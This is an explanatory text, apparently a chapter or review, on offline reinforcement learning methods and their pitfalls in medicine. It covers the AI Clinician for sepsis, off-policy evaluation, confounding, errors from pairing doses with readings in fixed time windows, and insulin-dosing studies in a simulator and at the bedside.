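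Double DQN helps little with an untried action, because both of its networks can make the same wrong guess. Both agents in the tandem experiment used Double DQN, and the passive one still failed.

*Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning* (BCQ), which Fujimoto and colleagues proposed, removes untried actions from the maximum. For a problem small enough for a table, the target is

target = r + γ max Q(s′, a′), over only those actions a′ that the records contain in state s′

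If the environment involves no chance and the records are complete sequences, the resulting policy performs at least as well as the recorded one from any recorded state. This guarantee does not hold in medicine, where a dose counts as recorded even if only one patient received it and survived by chance.

Exact matches are rare when doses and states vary continuously, so BCQ trains a second network to propose n actions that resemble the recorded ones. It adjusts each action by at most Φ and takes the one with the highest value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0 this is imitation learning, and with a very large n and Φ it approaches ordinary Q-learning. BCQ matched or beat the recorded policy in every test on simulated robots. It strongly outperformed an expert who acted at random 30% of the time, but simple imitation did better than BCQ when the expert was reliable.

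*Conservative Q-learning* (CQL) leaves every action available but lowers the values of those that the records lack. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add a penalty to the usual training error:

α [log Σₐ exp Q(s, a) − Q(s, recorded action)]

Here α sets the strength of the penalty. The first term is close to the highest estimate in the state, so the penalty is large when some other action looks better than the recorded one. If the recorded dose has a value of 5 and an untried dose 7, the bracket is 2.13. If the values are swapped, it is 0.13. With a large enough α, the learner will, with high probability, not overestimate its policy's value, although it can still overestimate the value of single actions. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues report that CQL often earned two to five times the return of earlier offline methods.

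The penalty also lowers the estimated value of untried actions that would have worked well, and it favours recorded actions whether they were good or bad. That may be why *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) found that CQL did worse on two simulated robots as the share of random behaviour in the data rose.

*Implicit Q-learning* never evaluates an untried action while it learns its values. Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, train V(s) on the recorded actions alone, with a lopsided squared error:

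error = τ (Q(s, a) − V(s))² if Q(s, a) is above V(s), and (1 − τ)(Q(s, a) − V(s))² if it is below

Q(s, a) then learns from the target r + γV(s′). At τ = 0.5, V is the average value of the recorded actions, and as τ approaches 1, V approaches that of the best one. Suppose the charts contain two doses, with values of 0 and 1. If the two are equally common and τ is 0.9, V is 0.9. But if only one chart in ten has the better dose, V is 0.5, so V reflects only part of the benefit of a good treatment that doctors seldom used. A higher τ would reflect more of that benefit but make V depend on fewer records. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) found that setting τ too high reduced implicit Q-learning's performance by 16.2%.

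The method obtains a policy by imitating the recorded actions, weighting each by exp(β(Q(s, a) − V(s))) to favour those whose estimated value Q(s, a) is higher than V(s). When β = 0, all actions have equal weight and the method is plain imitation.

Implicit Q-learning can still improve on every course of treatment in the records. If two patients passed through the same state, it can join the good start of one treatment to the good ending of the other. But V(s) can't exceed the value of the best action recorded in that state. If doctors have always avoided a dose that would have saved lives, implicit Q-learning has no example of it to imitate, BCQ will not propose it unless it is close to a dose they did give, and CQL will lower its estimated value. These methods discourage good untried doses as well as bad ones because the records contain no evidence to distinguish them.

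### Going online after a start from records

Researchers usually get past this limit by training the learner on records first and then letting it act. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) and *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) both treat online steps as scarce. Because no single method works best in every environment, they train several candidate policies offline and use the online steps to find those that will perform best after further training.

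In *Do You Really Need to Pretrain Q-Functions for Online RL Fine-Tuning?*, Dong, Polonsky and colleagues (2026) tested whether carrying over value estimates along with the policy helps online learning on six robot-arm tasks. They started each time with the same policy, trained by imitation, and compared values learned from the records with values that started at random. The pretrained values helped little, and on several tasks they made online learning worse.

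Their explanation is that the learner uses the records to estimate what an action is worth if the old policy takes over afterwards, while fine-tuning requires the action's value under the better policy to come. The two sets of values differed even when the old policy already succeeded almost every time. Three ways of aiming the offline training at a better policy failed to close the gap.

More varied experience did help. Dong and colleagues trained several policies on the same kind of data, let each one act, and started the online phase with the pooled results. This improved performance by 26% on average over ordinary pretraining of the values. The method requires a setting where several imperfect policies can act safely, which is much easier to provide in a robotics laboratory than in an intensive care unit.

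Fine-tuning can also make a policy worse before it makes it better. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL As Online RL Subroutines* (2025) fine-tuned a policy trained with implicit Q-learning on Hopper. The policy's performance dropped sharply at first, but after a million steps it was better than at the start. If a hospital's dosing policy followed the same course at one dose an hour, a million steps would be 28 days of treatment for about 1,490 patients, and the earliest patients would receive worse care than under the original offline policy.

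## Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

Sepsis is organ failure that develops when the body's response to an infection damages its own tissues. In intensive care, patients usually receive fluids through a drip and often vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Too little treatment can leave the organs without enough blood and too much can injure them, and doctors disagree about the right amounts. Hospital databases record their decisions, and sepsis has become a common test problem for offline RL in medicine.

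*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) presented the AI Clinician, the best-known attempt to learn sepsis treatment from hospital records.

### From charts to a table of doses

Komorowski and colleagues trained the AI Clinician on about 17,000 patients in MIMIC-III, a database of intensive care records. They divided each stay into four-hour windows and, as *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* describes, grouped similar sets of readings into clusters. Each cluster is one state, so two patients with similar readings are in the same state even if one is recovering and the other is getting worse. An action combines one of five levels of fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, giving 25 possible treatments. The outcome was scored +100 if the patient was alive after 90 days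 and –100 if not.

With so few states and actions, the values fit in a table and the system needs no neural network. The charts show how often each treatment led from one state to another. A standard procedure called policy iteration then computes the value of every state under the current policy, switches each state to the treatment with the highest value, and repeats both steps until the policy stops changing.

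Komorowski and colleagues reported that the treatments the AI Clinician chose had, on average, a reliably higher value than those doctors chose. They also reported that, in a large separate group of patients, mortality was lowest where the doctors' doses matched the system's. Neither test used the system's advice to treat patients, so both results depend on how well past hospital records can substitute for a trial.

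### Scoring a policy that nobody has followed

Suppose that in some state doctors give a high dose to one patient in four, and a new policy would give it to everyone. To estimate how the new policy would do, a researcher can count each high-dose patient four times, once for himself and three times for similar patients who got something else, and ignore the rest. This is importance weighting. For a whole stay, the weight of patient n is a product over all the decisions t:

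wₙ = ∏ₜ π_new(aₜ | sₜ) / π_doc(aₜ | sₜ)

Here π_new(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the new policy gives the recorded dose in that state, and π_doc(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that doctors give it. With Gₙ as the patient's return, the estimated value of the new policy is

V = (w₁G₁ + w₂G₂ + … + w_N G_N) / N

If the state contains everything that influenced both the doctors and the outcome, and the doctors' probabilities are correct, this estimate is right on average, but it can still be useless in practice because too few patients count. Suppose the new policy recommends one dose for each state, doctors choose that dose half the time, and a stay involves ten decisions. A single mismatch makes a patient's weight 0. All ten decisions match with probability (1/2)¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024, so out of 17,000 patients, about 17 remain, each with a weight of 1,024. If 80% of such patients survive, the standard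 error with 17 of them is almost 10 percentage points, which is too large to distinguish a policy that saves 75% of patients from one that saves 85%.

Real data can be almost as sparse. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained their own sepsis policy on MIMIC-III, with the same four-hour windows and 25 treatments. Of the 3,855 patients in their test set, an average of 25 had weights above zero. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 windows, compared with 13 for all patients, because a shorter stay gives the policy and the doctors fewer chances to disagree. Even a policy that always copied the doctors' most common choice matched the doctors' decisions throughout the stay for only 167 patients.

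Dividing by the sum of the weights instead of N gives a weighted estimate, which varies much less but is no longer right on average. In this case, returns could only lie between –100 and +100, but the unweighted estimates fell outside that range by many orders of magnitude. The weighted estimates were plausible but still too noisy to rank the policies.

When weights vary, researchers summarise how much data an estimate rests on with the *effective sample size*. Sun and Tang (2025), in *Exploring Time-Step Size in Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, use the formula

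ESS = (Σ wₙ)² / Σ wₙ²

Ten patients with equal weights have an effective sample size of 10. If one patient has a weight of 91 and the other nine have a weight of 1 each, the effective sample size drops to 1.2.

Sun and Tang avoid zero weights by evaluating a mixed policy that gives the recommended dose 90% of the time and otherwise follows the doctors' habits. In the ten-decision example, this would raise the effective sample size from about 17 to about 45, but the resulting score is for the mixed policy rather than the one the system recommends.

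The study used 18,377 stays in intensive care and kept 15% of them for the final test. For a policy that made decisions every four hours, the effective sample size was 162, and the estimated survival rate was 94.9%, with a confidence interval from 92.5% to 96.7%. That interval includes the doctors' own rate of 94.1%, so even this careful test leaves open whether the policy is slightly better than the doctors or somewhat worse.

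Choosing between candidate policies adds another bias. Sun and Tang found that estimated survival was close to 100% when the effective sample was small, and fell as the sample grew. Researchers who pick the policy with the highest score therefore tend to get one that happened to match the treatment of a few survivors. Q-learning has the same bias because it takes the highest of several noisy estimates, but here the error is in the test. Sun and Tang excluded candidates below a minimum effective sample size, though they had to set the cut-offs by hand.

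### How withholding treatment can win

In one of Gottesman and colleagues' tests, the policy with the best score gave no patient fluids or vasopressors. Only patients whose doctors never gave either treatment had nonzero weight in that score, and those patients were less ill to begin with.

Importance weighting should correct for this if the state includes how ill the patient is, but it can still fail. In an invented example with 1,000 patients, half are mildly ill and half severely ill. The mildly ill have a 97% chance of survival with or without treatment, and doctors treat half of them. The severely ill have a 70% chance with treatment and 30% without, and doctors treat all but one of the 500. Overall survival is about 83.5% under the doctors and would be 63.5% if nobody received treatment.

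The charts contain about 250 untreated patients with mild illness, each with a weight of 2. There is a 37% chance that they contain no untreated patient with severe illness. In that case, the weighted estimate for never treating anyone is 97%, well above the doctors' result. If the charts contain one such patient, that patient has a weight of 500, as much as the mildly ill patients combined. The estimate is then 98.5% if the patient lived and 48.5% if the patient died.

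A similar gap in the data can mislead the algorithm before testing begins. Gottesman and colleagues found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for patients with the highest SOFA scores, a measure of organ failure. Nearly all such patients in the records had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm favoured minimal treatment, which doctors had hardly tried. A doctor could recognise this mistake at once. It is the same extrapolation error that Fujimoto and colleagues saw in simulated robots.

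The learner's predictions can also be far too optimistic. Gottesman and colleagues scored survival as +100 and death as –100, and discounted these rewards by a factor of 0.95 per window. At the average length of stay, a policy with no deaths would be worth about 51, and the doctors' policy, with 21% mortality, was worth about 30. Their model of the data gave the learned policy a value of about 70, which would require no deaths and much shorter stays. A *doubly robust* estimate, which combines importance weights with such a model to reduce noise, made the learned policy look best. When they used the weights without the model, the learned policy's advantage disappeared.

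The AI Clinician's second result, lower mortality where patients' doses matched its recommendations, should also be read with caution. In tests of this kind, researchers plot mortality against the gap between the recommended dose and the dose the patient received. If mortality is lowest where the gap is zero, the plot forms a U and seems to support the policy. Gottesman and colleagues drew the same plots for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anybody. Both produced a U, and for vasopressors the plots for the random, no-treatment and learned policies were indistinguishable.

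For the policy of never treating, the gap is the dose that the doctor gave. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so mortality rises with the gap. The other policies give similar plots because of how researchers group the doses. The lowest level is no drug, and the other four each cover a quarter of the doses given. Most doses are small, so all but the top level are close to zero on the scale of the plot. The AI Clinician's pattern could therefore appear even if its advice were no better than chance, although this doesn't prove that the advice was that poor.

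### What the charts leave out

Both the learner and the test depend on the charts containing the doctors' reasons. When they don't, confounding can reverse the apparent effect of a treatment, as in this invented example:

| | Share of patients | Doctors give a high dose to | Survival on a high dose | Survival on a low dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mildly ill | 50% | 20% | 90% | 85% |
| Severely ill | 50% | 80% | 50% | 35% |

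The high dose is better for both groups. Giving it to everyone would save 70% of patients, against 60% for the low dose. But most patients who received the high dose were severely ill, so the charts show 58% survival on the high dose and 75% on the low dose. A learner without data on severity will therefore favor the low dose. Testing it on charts that also omit severity will give the same result, because doctors appear to choose each dose half the time and importance weighting returns the same 58% and 75%.

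*What a Data Release Must Preserve for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Lee, Zou and Kosorok, 2026) proves an exact condition for when a shortened record is still good enough to evaluate a new policy. For each action the new policy might take, all the histories that the record merges must have the same weight. The example fails this condition because a high-dose patient should have a weight of 5 if he is mildly ill and 1.25 if he is severely ill, and the record merges the two. Even with unlimited charts, and even if researchers knew that doctors gave the high dose to 20% of one group and 80% of the other, they could only narrow survival under the new policy to between 36% and 74%.

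Clustering carries the same risk even when the original chart is complete. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 clusters and repeated the procedure from different random starting points. The resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatments. With 200 clusters, agreement with that first policy fell to 14%. Most of those recommendations can't be the single best treatment for the patient, however well the policies score in off-policy evaluation.

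Hospital records are harder to learn from when they omit the reason for a decision. Doctors usually lower the vasopressor dose as a patient recovers, but they also stop the drug when a dying patient moves to comfort care. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) notes that records often have no label to separate these two situations. It cites studies in which 0% to 84% of deaths in intensive care followed withdrawal of life support.

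A system trained by imitation may copy doctors' withdrawal of vasopressors from comfort-care patients and recommend stopping the drugs for very sick patients who still want full treatment. Comparing its doses with the charts won't reveal the fault, because the charts contain the same withdrawals. An RL system that learns from survival could instead keep patients on vasopressors for too long, because death followed withdrawal in the charts. Researchers could exclude charts with comfort-care orders, but only if the hospital recorded those orders and their times.

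### The argument over the AI Clinician

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, examined the AI Clinician's treatment suggestions for individual patients, which an average score can hide. According to Sun and Tang, Jeter and colleagues also objected that four-hour windows may miss rapid changes in a patient's condition. If blood pressure falls and recovers within a window, its average can look normal.

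The reward, survival at 90 days, is another weakness because it depends on many things besides fluids and vasopressors. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) warn in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* against rewarding only good blood pressure instead, because a system could earn that reward by giving excessive vasopressor doses that cause long-term harm.

The treatments a learner can choose from also affect how often it uses each one. In their 2018 paper, Gottesman and colleagues let a learner decide only whether to put a patient on a ventilator, and it chose ventilation noticeably more often than doctors did. It had learned to recognise patients who needed more care, and ventilation was the only care it could give. When they added fluids and vasopressors to its options, the overuse disappeared. A sepsis policy that controls only fluids and vasopressors could likewise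 use them to make up for an antibiotic it can't prescribe.

In 2019, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues responded to the published reviews with a more detailed account of their work, *Understanding the artificial intelligence clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Three of the AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and Faisal, had also co-written both papers by Gottesman and colleagues, the first of which came out in 2018, some months before the AI Clinician. The developers and their critics therefore agreed on many of the problems, including that small effective samples and missing confounders can make a sepsis policy look better than it is. The 2019 guidelines conclude that RL on hospital records is most reliable for refining what doctors already do, a more modest aim than finding the optimal treatment.

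Later tests give more reasons for caution. Lu, Shahn and colleagues (2021), in *Is deep reinforcement learning ready for practical applications in healthcare*, trained a version of Double DQN on sepsis records. Its recommendations could change significantly with the input features, the length of the time windows, the reward or even the random seed. *Position: Reinforcement Learning in Dynamic Treatment Regimes Needs Critical Reassessment* (2024) reports more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset. Policies that acted at random scored better than RL under some rewards and evaluation methods.

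Some developers have tried to show doctors how uncertain the system is. *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning* predicts the full range of possible outcomes for each dose and trains several networks on resamples of the same patient records. Disagreement among the networks can reveal where the records are sparse, but it can't reveal a confounder missing from the records, because all the networks can confidently reach the same wrong answer. Pessimistic offline methods such as conservative Q-learning fail in the same way when a harmful dose is common in the records and looks safe.

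### Doses paired with later readings

In May 2026, Tang and colleagues reported in *npj Digital Medicine* that studies had paired patients' states with doses given before those states were known. Suppose a chart contains blood-pressure readings and vasopressor doses from eight o'clock to noon. Software averages the readings, adds up the doses or takes the highest, and stores both results under window 1. Because the results are stored together, it is easy to treat the average as the state and the doses as the action taken in response, even though the doctor gave the doses before the average could be known at noon.

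This invented patient has dangerously low blood pressure in the morning. Guidelines aim for at least 65 mmHg.

| Window | Average pressure | Vasopressor | Same-window pair | Corrected pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 08:00–12:00 | 55 | none | 55, none | 55, high |
| 12:00–16:00 | 75 | high | 75, high | 75, low |
| 16:00–20:00 | 72 | low | 72, low | 72, dose after 20:00 |

The doctor saw a pressure of 55 and gave a high dose, which raised the pressure to 75. She then reduced the dose. In the same-window pairs, however, she appears to have left a pressure of 55 untreated and given the high dose when it was already 75, so the rise in pressure caused by the drug looks like the reason for giving it.

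This would mislead even a cautious offline learner that avoids doses absent from the charts. For a pressure of 55, its example would be a dose of "none", and it would have no example of the high dose that helped. It would therefore stay close to a decision the doctors didn't make. Bootstrapping adds to the problem because the learner credits the dose in each pair with a change in condition that happened after the next dose had begun to work.

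A test set with the same pairing can't expose the fault. The importance weight compares the policy's choice with the dose next to the state in the chart, not with the doctor's real decision at noon. A policy that gives no drug at 55 therefore matches and keeps its weight, while one that gives the high dose doesn't match. Splitting the patients into training and test groups doesn't help, and neither does testing on a second hospital's data if the same software prepares its charts. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* found a related problem with fixed time windows that retrospective tests on similarly processed data also failed to detect.

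The fix is to shift the action index forward by one window, so that the state at noon goes with the dose given from noon to four. Sun and Tang already used this pairing in 2025. Their system builds each state from all the readings so far and the earlier doses, so the noon state still includes the morning's treatment. The last state in each stay has no later dose, so that pair is dropped.

Shifting the index still leaves some timing errors. If the pressure drops at one o'clock and the doctor raises the dose five minutes later, the shifted data pair the new dose with readings from before noon. The state then omits the reason for the dose, so a milder form of confounding remains. Shorter windows leave less time for such mismatches but add more decisions, which reduces the effective sample size.

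According to press coverage of Tang and colleagues' paper, the flaw affected about 80% of the studies they reviewed, produced wrong advice in nearly half of patient states, and changed simulated mortality by 8 to 10%. If the 80% figure is right, the error had become part of the field's standard way of preparing data. Researchers who reused earlier code would have copied both the error and the test that hid it. The effect on mortality in a real hospital would depend on how often doctors followed the advice.

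### One drug in 232 hospitals

The OVISS study, published in *JAMA* in 2025, used RL to learn only when to start one drug, vasopressin, in septic shock, rather than which of 25 combinations of fluids and vasopressors to give throughout a patient's stay. Septic shock is sepsis with blood pressure so low that the patient needs vasopressors despite adequate fluids. The study covered 14,453 patients in 232 hospitals.

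Off-policy evaluation is easier when the question is narrower. With two options at each decision instead of 25, a new rule is more likely to match the doctor's choice. At a 90% match rate per decision, 35% of patients would have been treated as the rule recommends through ten decisions, compared with 0.1% at a 50% match rate. Doctors can also judge a rule about starting one drug more easily than a table of combined doses. Practice is likely to differ across 232 hospitals in when they start vasopressin, which gives the learner examples of both early and late use in similar patients.

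Confounding remains, however. Doctors may add vasopressin because a patient looks sicker than they would expect from his measurements, or start it late because they didn't expect him to survive. The large number of patients reduces random error, but not the bias from such reasons if they are missing from the charts. No randomised trial of the OVISS rule appears to have been published, so it is still unknown whether following it saves lives.

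### Testing at the bedside

The developers of the AI Clinician planned to trial it in UK hospitals, according to *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients*, Imperial College London's announcement of the 2018 paper. Such a trial can begin in *shadow mode*, in which the system makes recommendations from live data but the treating doctors don't see them. Researchers compare the recommendations with what the doctors did and ask specialists to review the cases where the two differ.

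A bedside test checks for problems that old charts don't show. A live system can use only readings that have already arrived, so the test reveals whether it depends on laboratory results that come hours later. Reviewers can also spot dangerous advice, such as withholding vasopressors from a patient in shock, before anyone acts on it. If the system learned from wrongly paired charts, its advice at noon might resemble the dose the doctor gave that morning, and a reviewer who knows the patient could notice.

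But shadow mode can't show that a policy saves lives. When doctor and system disagree, the patient receives the doctor's dose, and nobody sees what the other dose would have done. Estimating the policy's effect on survival from shadow data therefore requires off-policy evaluation again. A further step is to show doctors the advice and let them decide whether to follow it, but those who follow it may differ from those who don't, and so may their patients. A fair comparison requires random assignment of individual patients or whole hospital units.

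In *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) reviewed the evidence for personalised fluid treatment, including RL, and judged it still mostly retrospective and useful mainly for forming hypotheses.

Trials of fluid treatment are a useful check on claims based on hospital records. In one trial in intensive care, giving less fluid did not reduce deaths compared with usual care. In another, in emergency departments, patients who got vasopressors earlier and less fluid died about as often as those who got more fluid. These results don't rule out a benefit from giving more fluid to some patients and less to others, since harms and benefits could cancel out in the average. In the ANDROMEDA-SHOCK-2 trial, doctors gave extra fluid only to patients whose circulation responded to it, and those patients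 needed organ support for less time. Still, a large drop in mortality from adjusting doses would be surprising, so a retrospective estimate that predicts one needs strong evidence.

A trial to provide that evidence would need about 6,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 20% to 18%. It would need about 900 in each group to have the same chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 15%.

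## Insulin dosing in a virtual trial and at the bedside

The only way to check an offline sepsis policy's estimated value against what it really achieves is to treat patients with it. For insulin dosing, researchers can use a simulator of diabetic patients that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepts as a substitute for animal tests. They can train a policy on records, estimate its value from those records, and then run it in the simulator to see whether the estimate was right.

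In *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) studied what happens when software sorts irregular hospital records into equal time windows, or bins. Of the 50 medical offline RL studies they reviewed, 43 used data resampled to regular intervals. The most common interval was four hours, as in the AI Clinician.

### Thirty virtual patients

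People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Their glucose rises when they have too little insulin, and too much insulin can lower it enough to kill them within hours. Doctors usually aim to keep glucose between 3.9 and 10.0 mmol/L.

The UVA/Padova simulator models how individual patients digest food and respond to insulin. Frost and colleagues used 30 of its virtual patients, split evenly among adults, adolescents and children. They trained the policy on 18, used six to decide when to stop training, and kept six for the final test. The policy's inputs are the patient's glucose, the current insulin rate, the time of day and any carbohydrate eaten, and it sets the insulin infusion rate. Each run lasts 48 hours but ends early with a heavy penalty if glucose drops below 0.6 or rises above 33.3.

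To stand in for the clinicians whose decisions fill real charts, they trained a PPO agent online in the simulator. They chose a version that had reached about 70 to 80% of the agent's best performance, which left room for improvement. The time between its decisions varied at random from ten minutes to two hours. They recorded 10 million ten-minute steps of its treatment and prepared the data in four ways:

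- The original version keeps every decision at the time it happened.
- The ten-minute version treats every step as a new decision, so an insulin rate that the agent set once and left for an hour appears as six decisions.
- The two-hour and four-hour versions average the glucose readings and insulin rates in each bin and add up the rewards.

They trained policies on each version with imitation learning and two cautious offline methods, implicit Q-learning and conservative Q-learning (CQL). They repeated the training 50 times for each combination of version and method, then used the resulting policies to treat the six test patients.

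When trained on the original records, implicit Q-learning and CQL clearly outperformed the agent that had produced the data. Their scores fell with the ten-minute version, fell further with two-hour bins and were lowest with four-hour bins. Every four-hour policy did worse than the agent it had learned from, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records. Among the resampled versions, only the ten-minute one led to any improvement on the agent, and that improvement was modest and limited to implicit Q-learning. With imitation learning from binned data, nearly every run ended early because glucose had reached an extreme.

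### How a cause becomes an effect

Frost and colleagues used the fix that Tang and colleagues recommended for sepsis data, pairing each dose with the average reading from the previous window. This pairing is still wrong when a clinician chooses a dose in response to a reading from the same window.

Suppose a nurse is looking after this invented patient:

| Time | Glucose (mmol/L) | Insulin (units per hour) |
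|---|---|---|
| 04:00–08:00 | 7 on average | 1 |
| 09:00 | 15 | 1 |
| 09:20 | not measured | nurse raises it to 4 |
| 10:30 | 12 | 4 |
| 11:50 | 9 | 4 |
| 12:00 | not measured | nurse lowers it to 1 |
| 12:00–16:00 | 7 on average | 1 |

The nurse saw a spike and gave more insulin, which brought glucose down. She then reduced the insulin. With four-hour bins, the same morning and afternoon become two rows:

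| Average glucose in the window before | Average insulin in this window | Average glucose in this window |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | 12 |
| 12 | 1 | 7 |

In the first row, a patient with normal glucose gets three times as much insulin and her glucose rises to 12. In the second, she gets less insulin and her glucose returns to 7. Insulin therefore appears to raise glucose, when it actually lowers it. The spike that led the nurse to raise the dose looks like a result of the higher dose, because it is included in the average for the window in which she raised it.

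To see how often this could happen in real records, Frost and colleagues examined 12,238 intensive care patients on continuous insulin infusions. They looked for high readings followed within four hours by an increase in insulin, and for low readings followed by a reduction or a stop. They found 39,342 pairs with a high reading and 2,049 with a low one. Over 70% of the pairs fell within a single bin, which reverses their apparent order, and the share grew with bin width.

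The high figure makes sense given how fast staff responded. The median delay was 14 minutes after a high reading and eight minutes after a low one. If a reading comes at a random moment and the response follows 14 minutes later, both fall in the same one-hour bin 77% of the time and in the same four-hour bin 94% of the time. Prompt care is therefore more likely than slow care to be reversed in the data.

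Averaging can also hide extremes, as with blood pressure in sepsis. In the real records, time bins often hid high and low glucose readings and merged several insulin changes into one.

### A retrospective test that repeats the error

Frost and colleagues estimated each policy's value with *fitted Q-evaluation*, which trains a second set of value estimates on the records. For each recorded step, the target is

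target = r + γ Q(s′, a′), where a′ is the dose that the new policy would choose in state s′

Fitted Q-evaluation estimates only the given policy's value, so it uses the dose that policy would choose in s′, whereas Q-learning would use the highest-rated dose. After training, the researcher averages the estimates over the patients' starting states to predict the policy's total reward.

The method doesn't need patients whose doctors happened to follow the new policy from start to finish, so it avoids the tiny effective samples of the sepsis studies. But it has to learn the effect of each dose from the recorded steps, and if those steps are wrong, its predictions will be wrong too.

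In the second row of the binned example, glucose was 12, the dose was 1 unit per hour, and the next average was 7. The patient's glucose was already falling because of the earlier, larger dose. If each window with average glucose in the target range earns a reward of 1, a learner may still conclude that 1 unit per hour is a good choice when glucose is 12. Fitted Q-evaluation uses the same row and gives that choice the same reward. Another patient with a glucose of 12 might stay high on 1 unit per hour and earn no reward. Bootstrapping then carries the inflated estimate to earlier windows.

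For policies trained on binned data, predicted returns were 1.5 to 3 times as good as the returns achieved in the simulator. The predictions showed large improvements over the original agent, but the policies only matched it or did worse. Starting the evaluation from patients not in the training data did not prevent the overestimates, because the value estimates still came from binned records.

By contrast, the predictions for implicit Q-learning and CQL were reasonably accurate on the original and ten-minute data. This suggests that fitted Q-evaluation can work in this simulator and that binning caused most of the overestimate. A developer using ten-minute data would have got a mediocre policy, but would probably have noticed that it was mediocre.

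### Keeping the real times

The remedy that Frost and colleagues recommend is to leave decisions at their recorded times and use a model that allows for unequal gaps. Mathematicians call it a *semi-Markov decision process*. If a decision stays in force for Δt steps, the learner's target becomes

target = r + γ^Δt V(s′)

Here s′ is the state at the next decision, and r is the discounted sum of all the rewards in between:

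r = p₁ + γp₂ + … + γ^(Δt − 1) p_Δt

With γ = 0.99 per ten-minute step, the update multiplies the value of the next state by 0.98 if the next decision comes after 20 minutes and by 0.89 if it comes after two hours. If decisions are always one step apart, the update is the same as the ordinary one.

In the invented example, the decision at 09:20 is now paired with the reading of 15 that prompted it. The insulin rate stays at 4 for 16 steps, until the nurse's next decision at noon, when the latest reading is 9. The learner's data now show high glucose, more insulin and then lower glucose, in the right order.

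It can also learn that an infusion rate may go unchanged for a long time. A rate that is safe for ten minutes may be dangerous if nobody returns for two hours. Policies trained on the ten-minute version had learned to rely on correcting the rate at every step, which was often impossible in a simulator with irregular decisions.

These policies also did worse than expected when they could act every ten minutes. Frost and colleagues suspect that this is because small mistakes accumulate. A two-hour infusion involves one decision in the original data but 12 in the ten-minute version. If each decision had a 1% chance of leading to a state unlike any in the records, the chance of this happening at least once in 12 decisions would be about 11%.

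Medical researchers rarely use models that account for varying time gaps between visits. Of the seven reviewed studies that did not resample their data, three had regularly spaced data, three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced, and only one, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, modelled the gaps.

Binning may hurt more or less elsewhere than it did in the virtual trial. Frost and colleagues point out that their simulated patients supply only a few measurements, so losing detail may matter more than it would with a full hospital chart. The gaps between decisions were also random, while real nurses return sooner to patients who are getting worse. All three methods were model-free, meaning they learned no model of the patient for planning.

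The design also does not separate two possible causes of the poor results. A policy trained on four-hour bins learned that each choice would last four hours, but in the test it had to choose every ten minutes or at random gaps of up to two hours. No test had it choose every four hours, so it isn't clear how much of the 60% loss came from false records and how much from the change of schedule. Both would matter in a hospital where staff act at irregular times.

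The remedy is also harder to apply to real charts than to simulated ones. The simulator recorded every decision, including those that left the insulin unchanged. A nurse who checks a patient and decides to change nothing may not record that decision, and software would then treat the intervals before and after it as one long gap.

### Sixteen patients in Shanghai

Of the 50 studies in the review, 45 tested their policies only on historical records. Two used a simulator, both for insulin, and three included a prospective trial in people. Frost and colleagues report that the three trials covered insulin for type 2 diabetes, electrical brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and a digital treatment for incontinence after prostate surgery.

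The insulin trial tested RL-DITR, a system that suggests insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, in which the body responds poorly to insulin. In *Optimized glycemic control of type 2 diabetes with reinforcement learning*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained the system on the records of 12,981 patients, covering almost 120,000 days of treatment.

RL-DITR first learns a patient model that predicts how glucose will respond to insulin. Its dosing policy then learns from recorded treatments and from simulated ones, in which the patient model supplies the results. Training also penalises doses that differ from the clinicians' doses, which limits how far the policy can exploit the patient model's mistakes. For patients from the training hospitals whose records it had not seen, the patient model's glucose predictions were off by an average of 2.13 mmol/L, about a third of the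 width of the target range.

The system also bins its data into seven periods a day: before and after each meal, and before bed. These bins are probably less harmful than arbitrary four-hour ones because they follow the ward's routine of meals, glucose checks and injections. But this is a guess, since Wang and colleagues did not test other ways of timing the data.

Before the trial, the researchers compared RL-DITR's doses with those of a panel of specialists for 40 patients. The system's doses differed from the panel's by an average of 1.18 units, compared with 1.46 for junior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years' experience and 0.95 for senior doctors. This shows that the system can imitate good doctors, but not that its doses improve health. The researchers also found that past patients had better glucose control when their doses were close to those the system would have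 given. But Gottesman and colleagues had shown for sepsis treatment that even a random policy can produce that pattern.

The bedside trial involved 16 patients on one ward in 2022, for up to five days each. A doctor reviewed the suggested doses twice a day and could reject them. Doctors accepted 90.2% of the suggestions, so the results reflect their decisions as well as the system's.

| Outcome | First 24 hours | Last 24 hours |
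|---|---|---|
| Average glucose from finger-prick tests | 11.1 mmol/L | 8.6 mmol/L |
| Time at 3.9–10.0 mmol/L | 61.4% | 85.5% |
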